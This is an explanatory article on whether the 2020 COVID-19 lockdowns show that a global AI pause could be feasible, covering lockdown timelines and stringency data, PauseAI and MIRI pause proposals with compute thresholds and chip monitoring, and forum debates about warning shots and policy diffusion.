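# Do the COVID-19 lockdowns show that a global AI pause is feasible?

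## What happened in 2020, and what would an AI pause ask for?

During the COVID-19 lockdowns of 2020 and 2021, governments legally ordered workplaces, schools or shops to close, or people to stay at home, to slow the spread of a new coronavirus. A global AI pause, so far only a proposal, would halt the development of AI systems more capable than today's in every country able to build them, either for a set time or until certain conditions are met. Some advocates of a pause cite the lockdowns as evidence that one could come quickly, because by April 2020 governments were keeping half of humanity at home, which hardly anyone had expected in January. The strength of this comparison depends on what those governments did and what a pause would require of them.

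### From Wuhan to half the world

On 23 January 2020 the Chinese authorities closed off Wuhan, the city of about 11 million people where doctors had found the first cases. Within days they extended the closure to most of the surrounding province. On 30 January the World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency.

Europe's lockdowns began locally in late February, when Italy sealed off eleven northern towns with some 50,000 inhabitants. On 9 March Italy's prime minister extended the restrictions to the whole country. Spain followed on 14 March, France on 17 March and the United Kingdom on 23 March. California's governor issued the first statewide stay-at-home order in the United States on 19 March. On the evening of 24 March the Indian prime minister gave more than 1.3 billion people about four hours' notice of a three-week lockdown. Wuhan reopened on 8 April.

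Hale, Angrist and colleagues, in *A Global Panel Database of Pandemic Policies (Oxford COVID-19 Government Response Tracker)*, compared 183 countries and found that only a handful had strong containment measures in early March. Most then moved to a high level of response within the same two weeks in the middle of the month, perhaps partly because they were watching one another. Governments later relaxed the rules on much more varied dates.

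By early April, governments had told about 3.9 billion people, half of the world's population, to stay at home, according to a count by the news agency AFP. The count included curfews and official advice as well as binding orders, so the share under a legal stay-at-home order was somewhat smaller.

The International Monetary Fund estimates that the world economy shrank by about 3% in 2020. In January of that year, it had forecast growth of 3.3%. Even in 2009, after the financial crisis, output barely fell. The 3% fall doesn't measure the effect of the lockdowns alone, because the pandemic itself also reduced output. Many people stopped travelling and eating out before any order required them to, and firms lost staff to illness and lost customers abroad. Heavy government spending partly offset these losses.

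No treaty obliged any government to lock down. National governments used emergency powers or older public health and disaster laws. In federal countries, lower levels of government made much of the decision. In the United States, governors issued the stay-at-home orders, and there was never a national one. The four governments of the United Kingdom each wrote their own rules, and in 2020 stay-at-home orders lasted 92 days in England, 99 in Wales, 68 in Scotland and 50 in Northern Ireland. A few governments, most famously Sweden's, declined to order people to stay home.

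The WHO could only advise. The International Health Regulations are a binding agreement that requires members to report outbreaks, but the recommendations the WHO issues under it have no legal force. When the WHO declared the emergency in January, it advised against travel restrictions, but many governments imposed them anyway.

### How strict the rules were

The usual measure of strictness is the Stringency Index of the Oxford COVID-19 Government Response Tracker. A large team of volunteers used news reports and official announcements to record the daily level of eight kinds of restriction, plus public information campaigns, in each country. *Variation in government responses to COVID-19* (Hale, Anania and colleagues, 2022) explains how the index is calculated.

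Each of the nine indicators has its own scale. For stay-at-home rules, 0 means no measure and 1 a recommendation. Level 2 is an order with exceptions for exercise, shopping and essential trips, and level 3 an order with almost no exceptions. If a rule covers only part of the country, the researchers take off half a point (travel controls at the border are exempt from this step). They divide the result by the top of the scale and multiply by 100. The index is the plain average of the nine scores. Their worked example, for a country they do not name, looks like this on a single day:

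| Indicator | Level | Top of scale | Where it applied | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School closing | 2 | 3 | Whole country | 66.67 |
| Workplace closing | No data | 3 | No data | 0 |
| Cancelled public events | 2 | 2 | Part | 75.00 |
| Limits on gatherings | 2 | 4 | Part | 37.50 |
| Public transport closing | 0 | 2 | No measure | 0 |
| Stay-at-home rules | 1 | 3 | Part | 16.67 |
| Limits on internal movement | 1 | 2 | Whole country | 50.00 |
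| International travel controls | 3 | 4 | Not applicable | 75.00 |
| Public information campaign | 2 | 2 | Part | 75.00 |

The scores add up to about 395.8, and dividing by nine gives 43.98. The country may well have been stricter than this, since a missing entry counts as zero. A full nationwide closure of workplaces would have raised its score to about 55.

India's lockdown scored 100, the maximum, in late March 2020, according to Drishti IAS's *Comparison of measures against Covid 19*. A country scores 100 only if all nine measures are at their highest level nationwide, including a closed border and a ban on gatherings of more than ten people.

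The index records official rules, and Hale and colleagues warn that it does not measure how well governments enforced them or whether they worked. It can also give different rules the same score. In spring 2020 the British and French stay-at-home orders both counted as level 2, though Hale and colleagues note that France, unlike Britain, required people to complete a form before leaving the house.

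### What a pause would require

A government that locked down alone still slowed the disease at home. But advocates of an AI pause expect that a country that stopped AI development alone would fall behind its rivals and the dangerous system would be built anyway, so their proposals are international from the outset. Two of these proposals are detailed enough to compare with the lockdowns. One comes from PauseAI, a campaign group founded in the Netherlands in 2023. The other is a draft agreement published in November 2025 by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. MIRI's main concern is superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks.

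In October 2024, PauseAI (2024) asked for a treaty that every United Nations member state would sign. Four months later, three international summits on AI safety had produced nothing legally binding, so PauseAI (2025) asked for a faster procedure that no single country could block. It called American and Chinese involvement crucial, though it still sought the support of all countries.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China. The two countries would be the first members of its Executive Council, which, according to MIRI's summary of the agreement, would decide unanimously. The coalition would then offer others access to AI infrastructure to encourage them to join, and impose economic sanctions on countries or companies that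 refused. If sanctions failed, members could disrupt the offending project. Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A pause by both countries without global enforcement might gain a couple of years.

#### What would stop

Both proposals set their main threshold in compute, the specialised chips and processing power used to train and run AI systems. Compute is measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and the total used in training roughly indicates how capable a model will be. PauseAI would forbid using more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train a general-purpose model unless its developers could guarantee its safety. The same rule would apply to models with more than a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and to any model whose developers expect it to score above 86% on MMLU, an exam-style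 test. OpenAI's GPT-4 reached about that score in 2023.

MIRI's limit is ten times lower. The draft by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Developers had passed the upper limit before the draft appeared. The researchers estimate that training took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. The proposal therefore goes slightly further than the word "pause" suggests, because companies could not repeat training runs of a size they have already completed. People could still use existing models.

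A limit on compute would also become less effective over time, because better algorithms need fewer operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed for a given level of capability fall threefold every year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a run of 10²² FLOP, small enough to need no permission, would match a run of 10²⁴ FLOP today. They therefore want to ban some AI research as well, though they admit that they dislike doing so. They expect the ban to affect few people, since only thousands or tens of thousands have the skills for this work.

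#### For how long

PauseAI wants the halt to last until people know how to build such systems safely and keep them under democratic control. The group accepts that this may never happen. It has since tightened its conditions for ending the pause. The April 2026 version of its proposal would let a large enough coalition of countries veto the release of a superhuman system even if it were safe (PauseAI, 2026).

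Scher and colleagues plan for a halt that could last decades, whereas England's stay-at-home orders in 2020 added up to about three months. Their suggested conditions for lifting the halt include a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and an established consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence.

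#### How anyone would check

Governments can find chips, even though they cannot see an algorithm from outside. Training the most capable models takes thousands of expensive chips that few companies can make. PauseAI's *The Feasibility of a Pause* names three chokepoints. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the most advanced chips, and Nvidia in California designs the leading processors. PauseAI describes all three as monopolies, which is a slight overstatement. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, and Huawei sells chips that a Chinese manufacturer makes without ASML's most advanced machines. Still, inspectors would need to cover only a handful of firms in a handful of countries, far fewer than in most industries.

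The same page argues that a ban in the United States, or even in California alone, would be enough at first because China is far behind. But MIRI had already estimated in 2025 that China was only six months behind.

The MIRI draft describes how coalition members would use the chokepoints to monitor chips. They would trace existing chips through sales records, intelligence services, electricity data, inspections and whistleblowers, and would register new ones as they leave the factory. Owners would have to move any cluster larger than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, into a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each performs very roughly 10¹⁵ useful floating-point operations (FLOP) a second in training, so an unmonitored group of 16 would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need about two years to reach 10²⁴. Inspectors would at first need physical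 access to the monitored sites to confirm that the chips were running existing models and not training new ones.

Engineers may eventually build some of this checking into the hardware. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) describe chips with a built-in limit on training, licences to operate them, and a global registry of who holds them. They concede that parts of this, especially the hardware changes, are not ready to deploy.

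Neither group of researchers claims that governments are ready. Scher and colleagues write that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and offer a staged version that starts with transparency and confidence-building, as arms control treaties usually do.

### Where governments stand in late 2026

By early December 2026, no leading AI country had halted the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, and neither the United States nor China had proposed a treaty to do so. But calls to slow down now come from well beyond campaign groups. *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026), published in September by the Singapore broadcaster CNA, reported such calls from within the field. It also quoted an expert who thought that slowing companies and countries could be harder than negotiating the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War.

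Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill, not yet passed by Congress, that comes closer to a pause than anything the US government has adopted. According to the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Sanders' office, the bill would ban superintelligence and suspend advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has clear rules and a process for reviewing models. Its definition of superintelligence is broad enough to include a system that only matches human abilities across a wide range of tasks. The bill is a national measure with no international agreement behind it, and the suspension could end as soon as the regulator was operating.

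## Who argues from the lockdowns to an AI pause, and how does the argument run?

People began to draw lessons for AI while some of the first lockdowns were still in force. The fullest early attempt is *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks*, a June 2020 post on LessWrong, a forum whose members had been discussing the dangers of AI for about a decade. X-risks, or existential risks, could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's future. The post is about how governments and populations behave when a catastrophe approaches. It was not written to defend an AI pause, which few people were proposing in 2020.

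### The predictions that failed

Much of what the author found was discouraging. Western European governments had prepared badly, reacted slowly and struggled to commit to a strategy. Many people on the forum had expected this, but the force of the eventual reaction surprised them. The author collected predictions from people who had underestimated it.

In the author's account, behavioural scientists advising the British government were nearly certain that people would not obey strict lockdown rules well enough. They thought other European governments were locking down mainly out of solidarity. Their doubts were one reason Britain delayed its lockdown, but compliance was higher than expected. Some of the scientists have since denied advising that the public would soon tire of restrictions. Tara Kirk Sell, who studies pandemic preparedness at Johns Hopkins University, said on a podcast that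 she had not had much faith in stay-at-home orders in the United States. She was surprised that they were possible and seemed to work, but she did not want to rely on them in the next pandemic.

Other forecasts came from people close to the forum. On 19 March 2020 the economist Robin Hanson warned governments not to expect much from copying only a few surface features of China's policy. By June, Germany and New Zealand had suppressed their first waves without China's harshest measures. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, predicted on 1 March that between 190 and 760 million people would eventually die of COVID-19. Three months later, forecasters at Good Judgment put the chance of more than 80 million deaths at 1%.

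The forecasts of deaths are weak evidence about what governments can do. They failed partly because early data suggested that 10–20% of infected people would need a hospital, whereas the author later estimated about 2.3% for Britain. The relevant forecasts for an AI pause are about which measures governments would order and whether people would obey. The author also picked the examples afterwards, looking for excessive pessimism, and admitted to having made no real prediction of a strong reaction beforehand. A similar search could have found many examples of excessive optimism from February 2020. The British and American examples are still good evidence because they concern specialists who misjudged the policy they worked on.

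### The strong late reaction

The author argues that officials and ordinary people neglect a danger while it is distant, then react more forcefully than most observers had expected when it is close. The reaction fades once the threat is no longer imminent. The author named this the "Morituri Nolumus Mori" effect, after a joke in a Terry Pratchett novel: "We who are about to die don't want to." A plainer name is the strong late reaction.

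The main evidence, apart from the failed predictions, is the behaviour of R, the average number of people each infected person infects. An epidemic grows when R is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. By the author's figures, R would have been 3 or 4 if nobody had taken precautions. In the United States, which had no coordinated national strategy, it hovered close to 1 for months. The author thinks this happened because people stayed at home and officials tightened the rules when cases rose, and both relaxed when cases fell. European lockdowns pushed R down to between 0.6 and 0.8, and Wuhan's pushed it to about 0.4. Deliberate policy therefore reduced transmission more than people's fear of infection would have done anyway.

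The author argued that the effect cannot replace advance planning and is limited in strength. If R had started at 1.5 or 2, the same response would have stopped the virus even in countries that had not responded until March, but if it had started at 8, the response would have failed. The author also suspected that AI might be too unfamiliar to frighten people the way a disease does.

*Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks* ends by imagining AI following the same pattern as COVID-19. Over a couple of years, the warning signs get slightly worse every day. Safety researchers raise the alarm, and most people ignore them. Smaller disasters occur, as the SARS and MERS outbreaks did before COVID-19, but nobody learns much from them, and governments and major news organisations say there is nothing to worry about. Then attitudes change suddenly, for no obvious reason, and governments restrict or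 ban AI development just before the crisis, or possibly when it is already too late. The piece concludes that even a short warning might make the outcome much better, although past performance suggests that governments would waste it.

That is a weaker claim than saying that a pause is feasible. Two readers' comments under the post support opposite views of how useful such a late ban would be. One reader argued that by the time governments panicked, developers might need only ten or a hundred times more compute to reach superintelligence, and better algorithms could close that gap within several years, even under a ban. Another endorsed the theory that leaders in a crisis adopt whatever policies are already circulating in prestigious places. If so, a detailed plan that everyone ignores today could matter a great deal later.

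The post also quotes a more hopeful remark from a 2020 interview with Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies existential risk. Speaking about global problems in general, Ord said that the measures governments had taken, and the public's support for them, should increase confidence that "when the stakes are high we can take decisive action". His other claim, that nations had been able to come together in ways people might not have thought possible, is harder to accept. Governments acted at about the same time, but each acted largely for itself, and a global AI pause would need much more cooperation.

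### From a lockdown of people to a lockdown of AI

In early May 2023, days after the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about the technology, an activist on the Effective Altruism Forum called for an emergency lockdown of the global AI industry. The activist argued that COVID-19 had shown how abruptly public opinion can change, but thought AI would be a harder case because opinion would have to change before the deaths began.

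A commenter on LessWrong later developed the idea of an "AI lockdown" in more detail. Early in the pandemic, governments could not tell who had the virus, so the safest course was to keep everyone apart. Once they had tests and contact tracing, they could isolate only the people likely to be infected, at a much lower cost. The commenter thought AI was still at the first stage. Nobody knew which systems would be dangerous or which safety methods would work, so it made sense to stop until researchers knew more. Stopping would be expensive, but societies had accepted high costs to prevent COVID-19 deaths, and human extinction would be far worse.

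The same commenter doubted that this would happen soon. People would first have to realise that AI might match human abilities in the near future, then believe that it could threaten humanity's survival, and then see a pause as a promising answer. After that, somebody, ideally a president or prime minister, would need a detailed plan. The commenter hoped this could happen within several years.

Someone replied that several years might be too long, but that beliefs could change very quickly. They said that with the lockdowns, people had gone "from 'doubt' to 'doing'" in a short time once the evidence was overwhelming. They therefore emphasized having the plan ready and finding demonstrations that might convince people before a disaster did.

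### Whether a pause is possible and whether it is justified

The commenter used the lockdowns mainly to argue that a pause would be reasonable, while the person who replied used them to argue that one could come about quickly. These claims need different evidence. Someone who thinks the lockdowns were a terrible mistake can still accept them as proof that governments can impose drastic restrictions at short notice. It is also possible to believe that the lockdowns saved millions of lives but doubt that the same governments could stop AI development.

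People debating a pause often disagree about whether it is feasible and whether it is desirable. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* describes a 2023 debate among people who all considered AI dangerous but could not agree on what a pause meant, whether it was possible, or whether it would make things better or worse. *AI pause will likely backfire* argues that governments are unlikely ever to establish a global pause that achieves its purpose. It separately opposes such a pause even if governments could establish one, because the institutions needed to enforce it would make a permanent world tyranny more likely.

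Matthew Barnett worries that a pause might last too long, so evidence that governments can impose sweeping restrictions would not reassure him. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, he doubts that companies could prove their systems safe within decades if governments required it. Meanwhile, unused computing power would build up, so lifting the pause could cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Governments might foresee this and keep extending the pause.

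PauseAI's founder, Joep Meindertsma, took the opposite view of the risk in an interview for Clearer Thinking's *Should we pause AI development* (2024). He argued that societies can reverse a pause whenever they choose but could not undo the creation of superhuman AI. The disagreement is partly about how hard it is to end an emergency measure, and the lockdowns offer some evidence on that.

Opponents of a pause use the comparison too. In The Patriot Post's *AI Panic and COVID* (2026), the conservative activist Gary Bauer asks whether fear of AI is "this election year's COVID". He claims that Democratic governors used the virus as an excuse to shut down the economy, and that Democrats were using AI in a similar way before the midterm elections. His history is unreliable, since many Republican governors also issued stay-at-home orders. But advocates who cite the lockdowns to show that governments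 can act decisively have a practical problem, because the example will remind part of their audience of governments abusing their power.

### What PauseAI says

PauseAI, the best-known group devoted to a pause, seems to make little use of the comparison. As of February 2026, it did not mention the lockdowns on its feasibility page. Most of its precedents are treaties. They include the Non-Proliferation Treaty on nuclear arms, the conventions against biological and chemical weapons, and the Montreal Protocol, under which countries stopped making nearly all the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The group also cites the abolition of slavery as a reform that succeeded despite strong economic interests against it.

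Human cloning is the precedent on the page that most resembles the lockdowns. In 2005 the United Nations adopted a non-binding declaration calling on countries to ban it. PauseAI counts about 60 countries that have since banned it fully or partly, and nobody has verified a case of a cloned human. PauseAI infers that many separate national laws might be enough to stop a dangerous technology. But governments and companies expect far more profit and military power from AI than anyone expected from cloning.

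A long account of the group's strategy from mid-2026, by da Rui and Fournes, in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, does not mention the lockdowns either. Fournes is PauseAI's chief executive. The two writers list five conditions for an international pause:

- enough visible public support to make signing a treaty politically rewarding
- sufficient agreement among elites that a pause is the responsible course
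- enough political will in several major powers to make refusal unattractive
- a technical and legal framework that is ready to use
- the ability to turn a sudden opportunity into political action

They expect that a triggering event will almost certainly create that opportunity. They argue that such an event can briefly make the politically impossible achievable, but only for a movement that already exists. This is close to the strong late reaction, with much more emphasis on preparation. PauseAI likewise says on its feasibility page that it wants to be ready to guide politicians if there is a warning shot, meaning a harmful but survivable AI incident that makes a larger danger plain.

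The lockdowns would fit best with PauseAI's argument against fatalism. Da Rui and Fournes call the belief that nobody can stop AI development a self-fulfilling prophecy, because people who hold it do not try. Katja Grace, an AI researcher, similarly writes in *AI pause the case for ASAP* (2026) that a major obstacle to support for a pause is people's sense that it is impossible, and that achieving one pause would make a second much easier. Britain's delay in March 2020 gives some support to the idea that such doubts can be self-fulfilling, if advisers' doubts about compliance did help cause the delay. But confidence can remove only some obstacles. A government that refuses to stop because it expects its rivals to cheat also needs a way to check on them.

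One of the first replies to Grace raised COVID-19 as a counterexample. The commenter doubted that the world was still as prepared for a pandemic as in 2020, because the restrictions had become so divisive. Other commenters preferred a newer precedent, the US government's controls on Anthropic's model Fable in mid-2026, which they took as evidence that the government can restrain AI companies quickly. One objected that blocking a model's release doesn't help if its developer can keep building more powerful ones.

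PauseAI may prefer treaties to lockdowns as an example because treaties are closer to what it wants. Its *Building the Pause Button* says the group does not expect any single country to pause, because a country that speeds up keeps the benefits while the whole world shares the risk. Treaties are the usual remedy for that kind of problem, and governments did not face it when they locked down. PauseAI also tries to appeal to people of all parties, which is another reason to avoid an example as divisive as the lockdowns.

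Other prominent advocates argue on different grounds. In *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, David Krueger (2026) of the University of Montreal calls for an immediate, indefinite and international moratorium. He points to opinion polls and to the US elections of November 2026, in which 40 of 41 ballot measures on data centres went against the industry. He and his co-authors propose a "hardwired" pause, in which manufacturers would stop making chips that can train AI and instead make chips that can only run approved models. They estimate that governments could locate and control more than 99.9% of existing chips. Transformer's *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* appeals to national self-interest, on the grounds that no government wants to lose control of its military systems. Some supporters of a pause cite Germany's decision to abandon nuclear power after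 the Fukushima accident of 2011.

The argument from the lockdowns appears mostly in forum posts and comments. No leading campaigner seems to rely on it, and refuting it would not affect most of the case for a pause.

### The argument step by step

None of these writers sets the argument out in full. A strong version, combining their points, would go like this:

1. In early 2020, many well-informed people thought that most governments would not impose lockdowns, or that the public would not obey them.
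2. Within weeks most governments did impose them, at enormous cost and without a treaty, and most people at first complied.
3. Expert opinion that a drastic restriction is politically impossible is therefore a poor guide to what governments will do once a danger seems imminent.
4. Advanced AI could come to seem an imminent danger while there is still time to stop it.
5. If it did, the governments that matter could agree on a halt and enforce it, especially if they had a plan ready.
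6. A global AI pause could therefore come about quickly, even if it looks impossible now.

The first two steps are historical claims and are mostly sound. The third generalises from one episode. Well over a hundred countries locked down, but their governments were watching one another and facing the same virus in the same few weeks, so the lockdowns were far from independent tests.

The fourth and fifth steps are about AI, and the lockdowns cannot establish them. An existence proof shows that something is possible because something of the same kind has already happened. The lockdowns prove that governments can suddenly impose very costly restrictions on their own populations. Treating an AI pause as another case of this assumes that AI would alarm governments in a similar way and that rival powers could trust each other enough to stop.

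### How far the argument could move someone's mind

Even a loose comparison can count as evidence, and a simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much. Suppose that in January 2020 someone thought there was a 10% chance that a global AI pause is feasible. Out of 1,000 imaginary worlds, a pause would be feasible in 100 and not in the other 900. How much the lockdowns should change this estimate depends on how much more often they would happen in the 100 worlds than in the 900.

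Suppose a pause is feasible in 100 of 1,000 possible worlds, or 10%. Suppose also that governments would lock down against a new virus in 60% of those 100 worlds and in 20% of the other 900, which makes lockdowns three times as likely where a pause is feasible. Lockdowns would then happen in 60 worlds where a pause is feasible and 180 where it isn't. A pause is feasible in 60 of these 240 worlds, so observing lockdowns raises the estimate from 10% to 25%.

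If governments would instead lock down in 60% of the first group and 50% of the second, lockdowns are only 1.2 times as likely when a pause is feasible. They happen in 60 worlds of the first group and 450 of the second, so the estimate becomes 60 out of 510, or about 12%.

The starting point matters as well:

| Estimate before the lockdowns | If lockdowns are 1.2 times likelier | If lockdowns are 3 times likelier |
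|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| 10% | 11.8% | 25% |
| 50% | 54.5% | 75% |

The larger ratio would suit someone who thinks the main obstacle to a pause is governments' reluctance to accept large losses, since the lockdowns tested that reluctance. If the main obstacle is instead rivalry between the United States and China, the smaller ratio would fit better, because each could lock down without the other's cooperation. Anyone who first formed an opinion about an AI pause after 2020 has probably already taken the lockdowns into account, at least vaguely, and should not count them again.

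## Why did governments act so fast, and would AI give them the same reason?

In March 2020 most rich countries restricted daily life within about two weeks of one another, without having agreed to. If each government was reacting to its own outbreak, an AI pause would probably need a danger that became obvious in every important country at once. But if governments were mostly copying each other, a few countries acting first might be enough to start a pause.

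### Did governments copy one another?

*Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries* (Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues, 2020) covers 36 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, from 15 January to 30 March 2020. It uses the Oxford tracker to find the day each government first applied each of five measures nationwide: school closures, workplace closures, bans on public events, limits on internal movement and public information campaigns. Four of the five spread to almost 80% of the countries within two weeks in March, although the countries differed widely in their hospitals, populations and outbreaks.

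The researchers then estimated what made a government that had not yet adopted a measure more likely to do so on a given day, counting from the country's first confirmed case. Each additional government in the same region that had already adopted the measure raised the rate of adoption by 32% (95% confidence interval 13% to 54%). They assumed that this effect compounds, so in their model a government with five earlier adopters in its region was about four times as likely to act on any given day as one with none. The number of deaths in the country was a poor predictor, with a very imprecise estimate that, if anything, suggested slower action where more people had died. Stronger democracies acted later, but their neighbours' decisions influenced them more.

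Imitation is hard to separate from shared alarm. Sebhatu and colleagues counted adopters by region because a common threat should push all countries at once, while imitation should be strongest among neighbours. The effect was weaker when they counted adopters across the whole OECD. Allowing for the WHO's description of the outbreak as a pandemic on 11 March changed the results little. But neighbouring countries were watching the same overcrowded Italian hospitals, and an Austrian minister might have closed schools because of them even if Italy had not closed its own.

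*Decision-Making in the Dark* (Curini, Daniele and Stanig, 2025) found a similar pattern over a longer period, January 2020 to March 2022. OECD governments tended to tighten their rules in the days after their neighbours did, but did not follow when neighbours relaxed theirs. *Policy emulation and government intervention*, a summary that one of the three researchers wrote for the free-market institute ECAEF, puts the influence of neighbours' strictness at about twice that of an equally unusual rise in deaths at home. Governments copied the countries closest to them, even when countries further away had contained the virus better.

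Katja Grace thinks rules on AI could spread in a similar way. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), she argues that much coordinated behaviour needs no agreement, though people picture coordination as one huge agreement that every country is tempted to break. For example, people everywhere avoid eating sand because nobody gains from it, and they avoid Victorian dress because it would look odd. Governments might separately adopt similar rules on AI because none wants to lose power to machines, or because a norm spreads between them. Her closest real example is human genetic modification, which very different countries have mostly avoided. A scientist in China who edited the genes of babies went to prison.

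The lockdowns are a better example of this happening quickly than any of her examples. Treaties often take years to negotiate, but governments locked down in 2020 without waiting for one. Uncertainty may even have helped. Sebhatu and colleagues suggest that when nobody knows whether a policy works, a government that follows the others at least avoids being accused of acting slowly. Ministers are likely to be at least as uncertain about AI.

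But if governments were copying each other, the lockdowns of 36 countries reflect far fewer than 36 independent judgements about the danger. Copying would also be less useful for AI, because a pause that 80% of countries joined would achieve little if the United States or China did not. Those two countries are also distant rivals, whereas the copying in 2020 was strongest between neighbours.

### A danger that people could see

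One government also has to go first. China and Italy locked down when people were already dying and hospitals were filling up. Most people who doubt that an AI pause could come as quickly think governments will not get such a clear signal from AI in time.

The philosopher Stefan Schubert had considered the general problem four years before the pandemic. Schubert's *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016) argues that forecasters often underestimate how hard people will work to avoid a disaster, partly because it is easier to extend a trend than to imagine the response to it. The strong late reaction of 2020 fits this well. But Schubert also listed conditions under which people are more likely to carry on until it is too late:

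- The disaster arrives too fast for them to react.
- It is unclear whether it will happen, or the people who could act cannot easily observe it.
- They can observe it, but more immediate concerns seem more pressing, especially to voters.
- Conflict gets in the way, or each party hopes that others will bear the cost.
- The problem is technically harder than they first thought.

By mid-March 2020, few of these conditions applied to COVID-19. Governments could count cases and deaths, voters were thinking about little else, and each country benefited from its own lockdown. The virus spread quickly, but seven weeks still passed between the closure of Wuhan and the first national lockdown in Europe.

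AI looks worse on most of the list. Schubert suggested that the danger from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do nearly everything people can, might be hard to observe in advance. Rivalry between the United States and China is an obvious source of conflict. How much time governments would have depends on whether AI improves gradually or in a sudden jump.

Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at DeepMind, looked at the gradual case, which many people consider safer, in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020). "Slow" here is still fast by ordinary standards, since it means that the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. At that pace, governments could learn from problems with weaker systems, act on warning signs and agree in time that the danger was serious.

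Krakovna points out that governments had all these advantages with COVID-19 and mostly wasted them. They had experience of SARS but did not apply it well to a virus that people could spread without symptoms. Western countries had at least a month to buy protective equipment and expand testing while the disease spread in China, and most did neither. In March, people were still dismissing it as no worse than flu. She expects the same with AI, where playing down the risk can seem prudent and calling for early action can seem like panic.

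Readers disagreed about how far this applies to AI. One noted that most institutions took about two months to act in 2020, which was too slow for a virus but would be fast enough if gradual AI progress gave them years to respond. This reader also thought that weaker AI systems would have the same underlying faults as stronger ones, so people could learn from them. And governments can prevent companies from deploying a dangerous AI system, but they can't prevent new diseases from appearing. Another, more pessimistic reader expected AI risk to become a party-political issue and dangerous systems to find human allies.

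The more optimistic reader conceded that a slowly growing AI danger might never cause the sense of crisis that made governments hurry in 2020. Extra years of warning help only if governments act during them, and governments wasted the warning period they had with COVID-19. But Krakovna thought they reacted faster to the Omicron variant in late 2021 than to the original virus, which gave her some hope that governments learn from repeated, similar warnings.

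Britain's experience suggests that a government may not act in time even when the danger is visible. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (November 2025) concluded that the response of the country's four governments was often "too little, too late". Social Care Today's *Covid Inquiry* (2025) reports that the inquiry called February 2020 "a lost month" and found that Prime Minister Boris Johnson chaired none of the government's emergency meetings that month.

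By 16 March Italy had been under a national lockdown for a week. *Government failures in early pandemic response cost 23,000 lives, inquiry finds* (Tanner, 2025) reports that if England had locked down that day instead of on 23 March, about 23,000 fewer people would have died by July, a reduction of 48%. This figure comes from a model, so it depends on assumptions about how people would have behaved a week earlier. Still, the short delay clearly led to many deaths. Britain could recover from its mistake, but people who fear superintelligence think that a government that stopped its development a week too late might have no chance to recover.

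### Would a warning shot be enough?

A smaller AI disaster might make the larger danger visible, but Nate Soares, then the head of MIRI, was sceptical. In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022), he treated the aftermath of COVID-19 as a test of whether governments learn from such events. The pandemic had killed millions of people, and it may have begun with a laboratory accident. Soares thought governments should at least have been able to agree on a ban on gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more infectious or more harmful to study them. In his view, only a handful of researchers had much interest in continuing it.

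Soares had urged people concerned about existential risk to work on this as practice for AI. He wrote that by October 2022 they had achieved "approximately nothing" and the US government was still funding the research. AI would be much harder because companies stand to make enormous profits and the argument for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract. Anyone counting on a warning shot would therefore have to explain why sensible advisers would have much more influence next time.

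Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, replied that the only good counterargument he had heard was that governments are large and inconsistent, so they can fail at one task and succeed at a harder one. COVID-19 is a single example, and he suggested there might still be a 10% chance of a sane response to AI. Another commenter pointed out that few states have built nuclear weapons, even though states have far stronger reasons to want them than to want risky virus research. Kaj Sotala was less encouraging. He recalled a researcher's conclusion that things such as chemical weapons and human cloning are "easy to ban as long as nobody really wants to have them", but plenty of governments and companies want advanced AI.

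Some replies were about companies. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, expected a warning shot to help mainly by making AI developers more willing to adopt safety techniques. Thomas Larsen put the chance of a warning shot below 10%, but thought that if one came, it was about 80% likely to shift effort towards safety and make developers more cautious.

The forecaster Eli Lifland thought warning shots were much more likely, at 75%, but doubted that they would change the outcome. He guessed that safety advocates had a 50% chance of having a good plan ready, a 35% chance of having enough influence to carry it out, and a 5% chance that the plan would turn a disastrous future into a good one. These are quick guesses, and multiplying all four gives about a 0.7% chance of success, which Lifland considered fairly high for such a difficult problem.

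US policy on virus research has changed more than Soares expected. The change had a precedent in October 2014, when the Obama administration, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, paused funding for gain-of-function work on influenza, SARS and MERS. The pause lasted until December 2017. In May 2024 the Biden administration announced stricter oversight of risky experiments. A year later President Trump ordered an end to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight. He also suspended funding for such research in the United States until officials had written a new policy.

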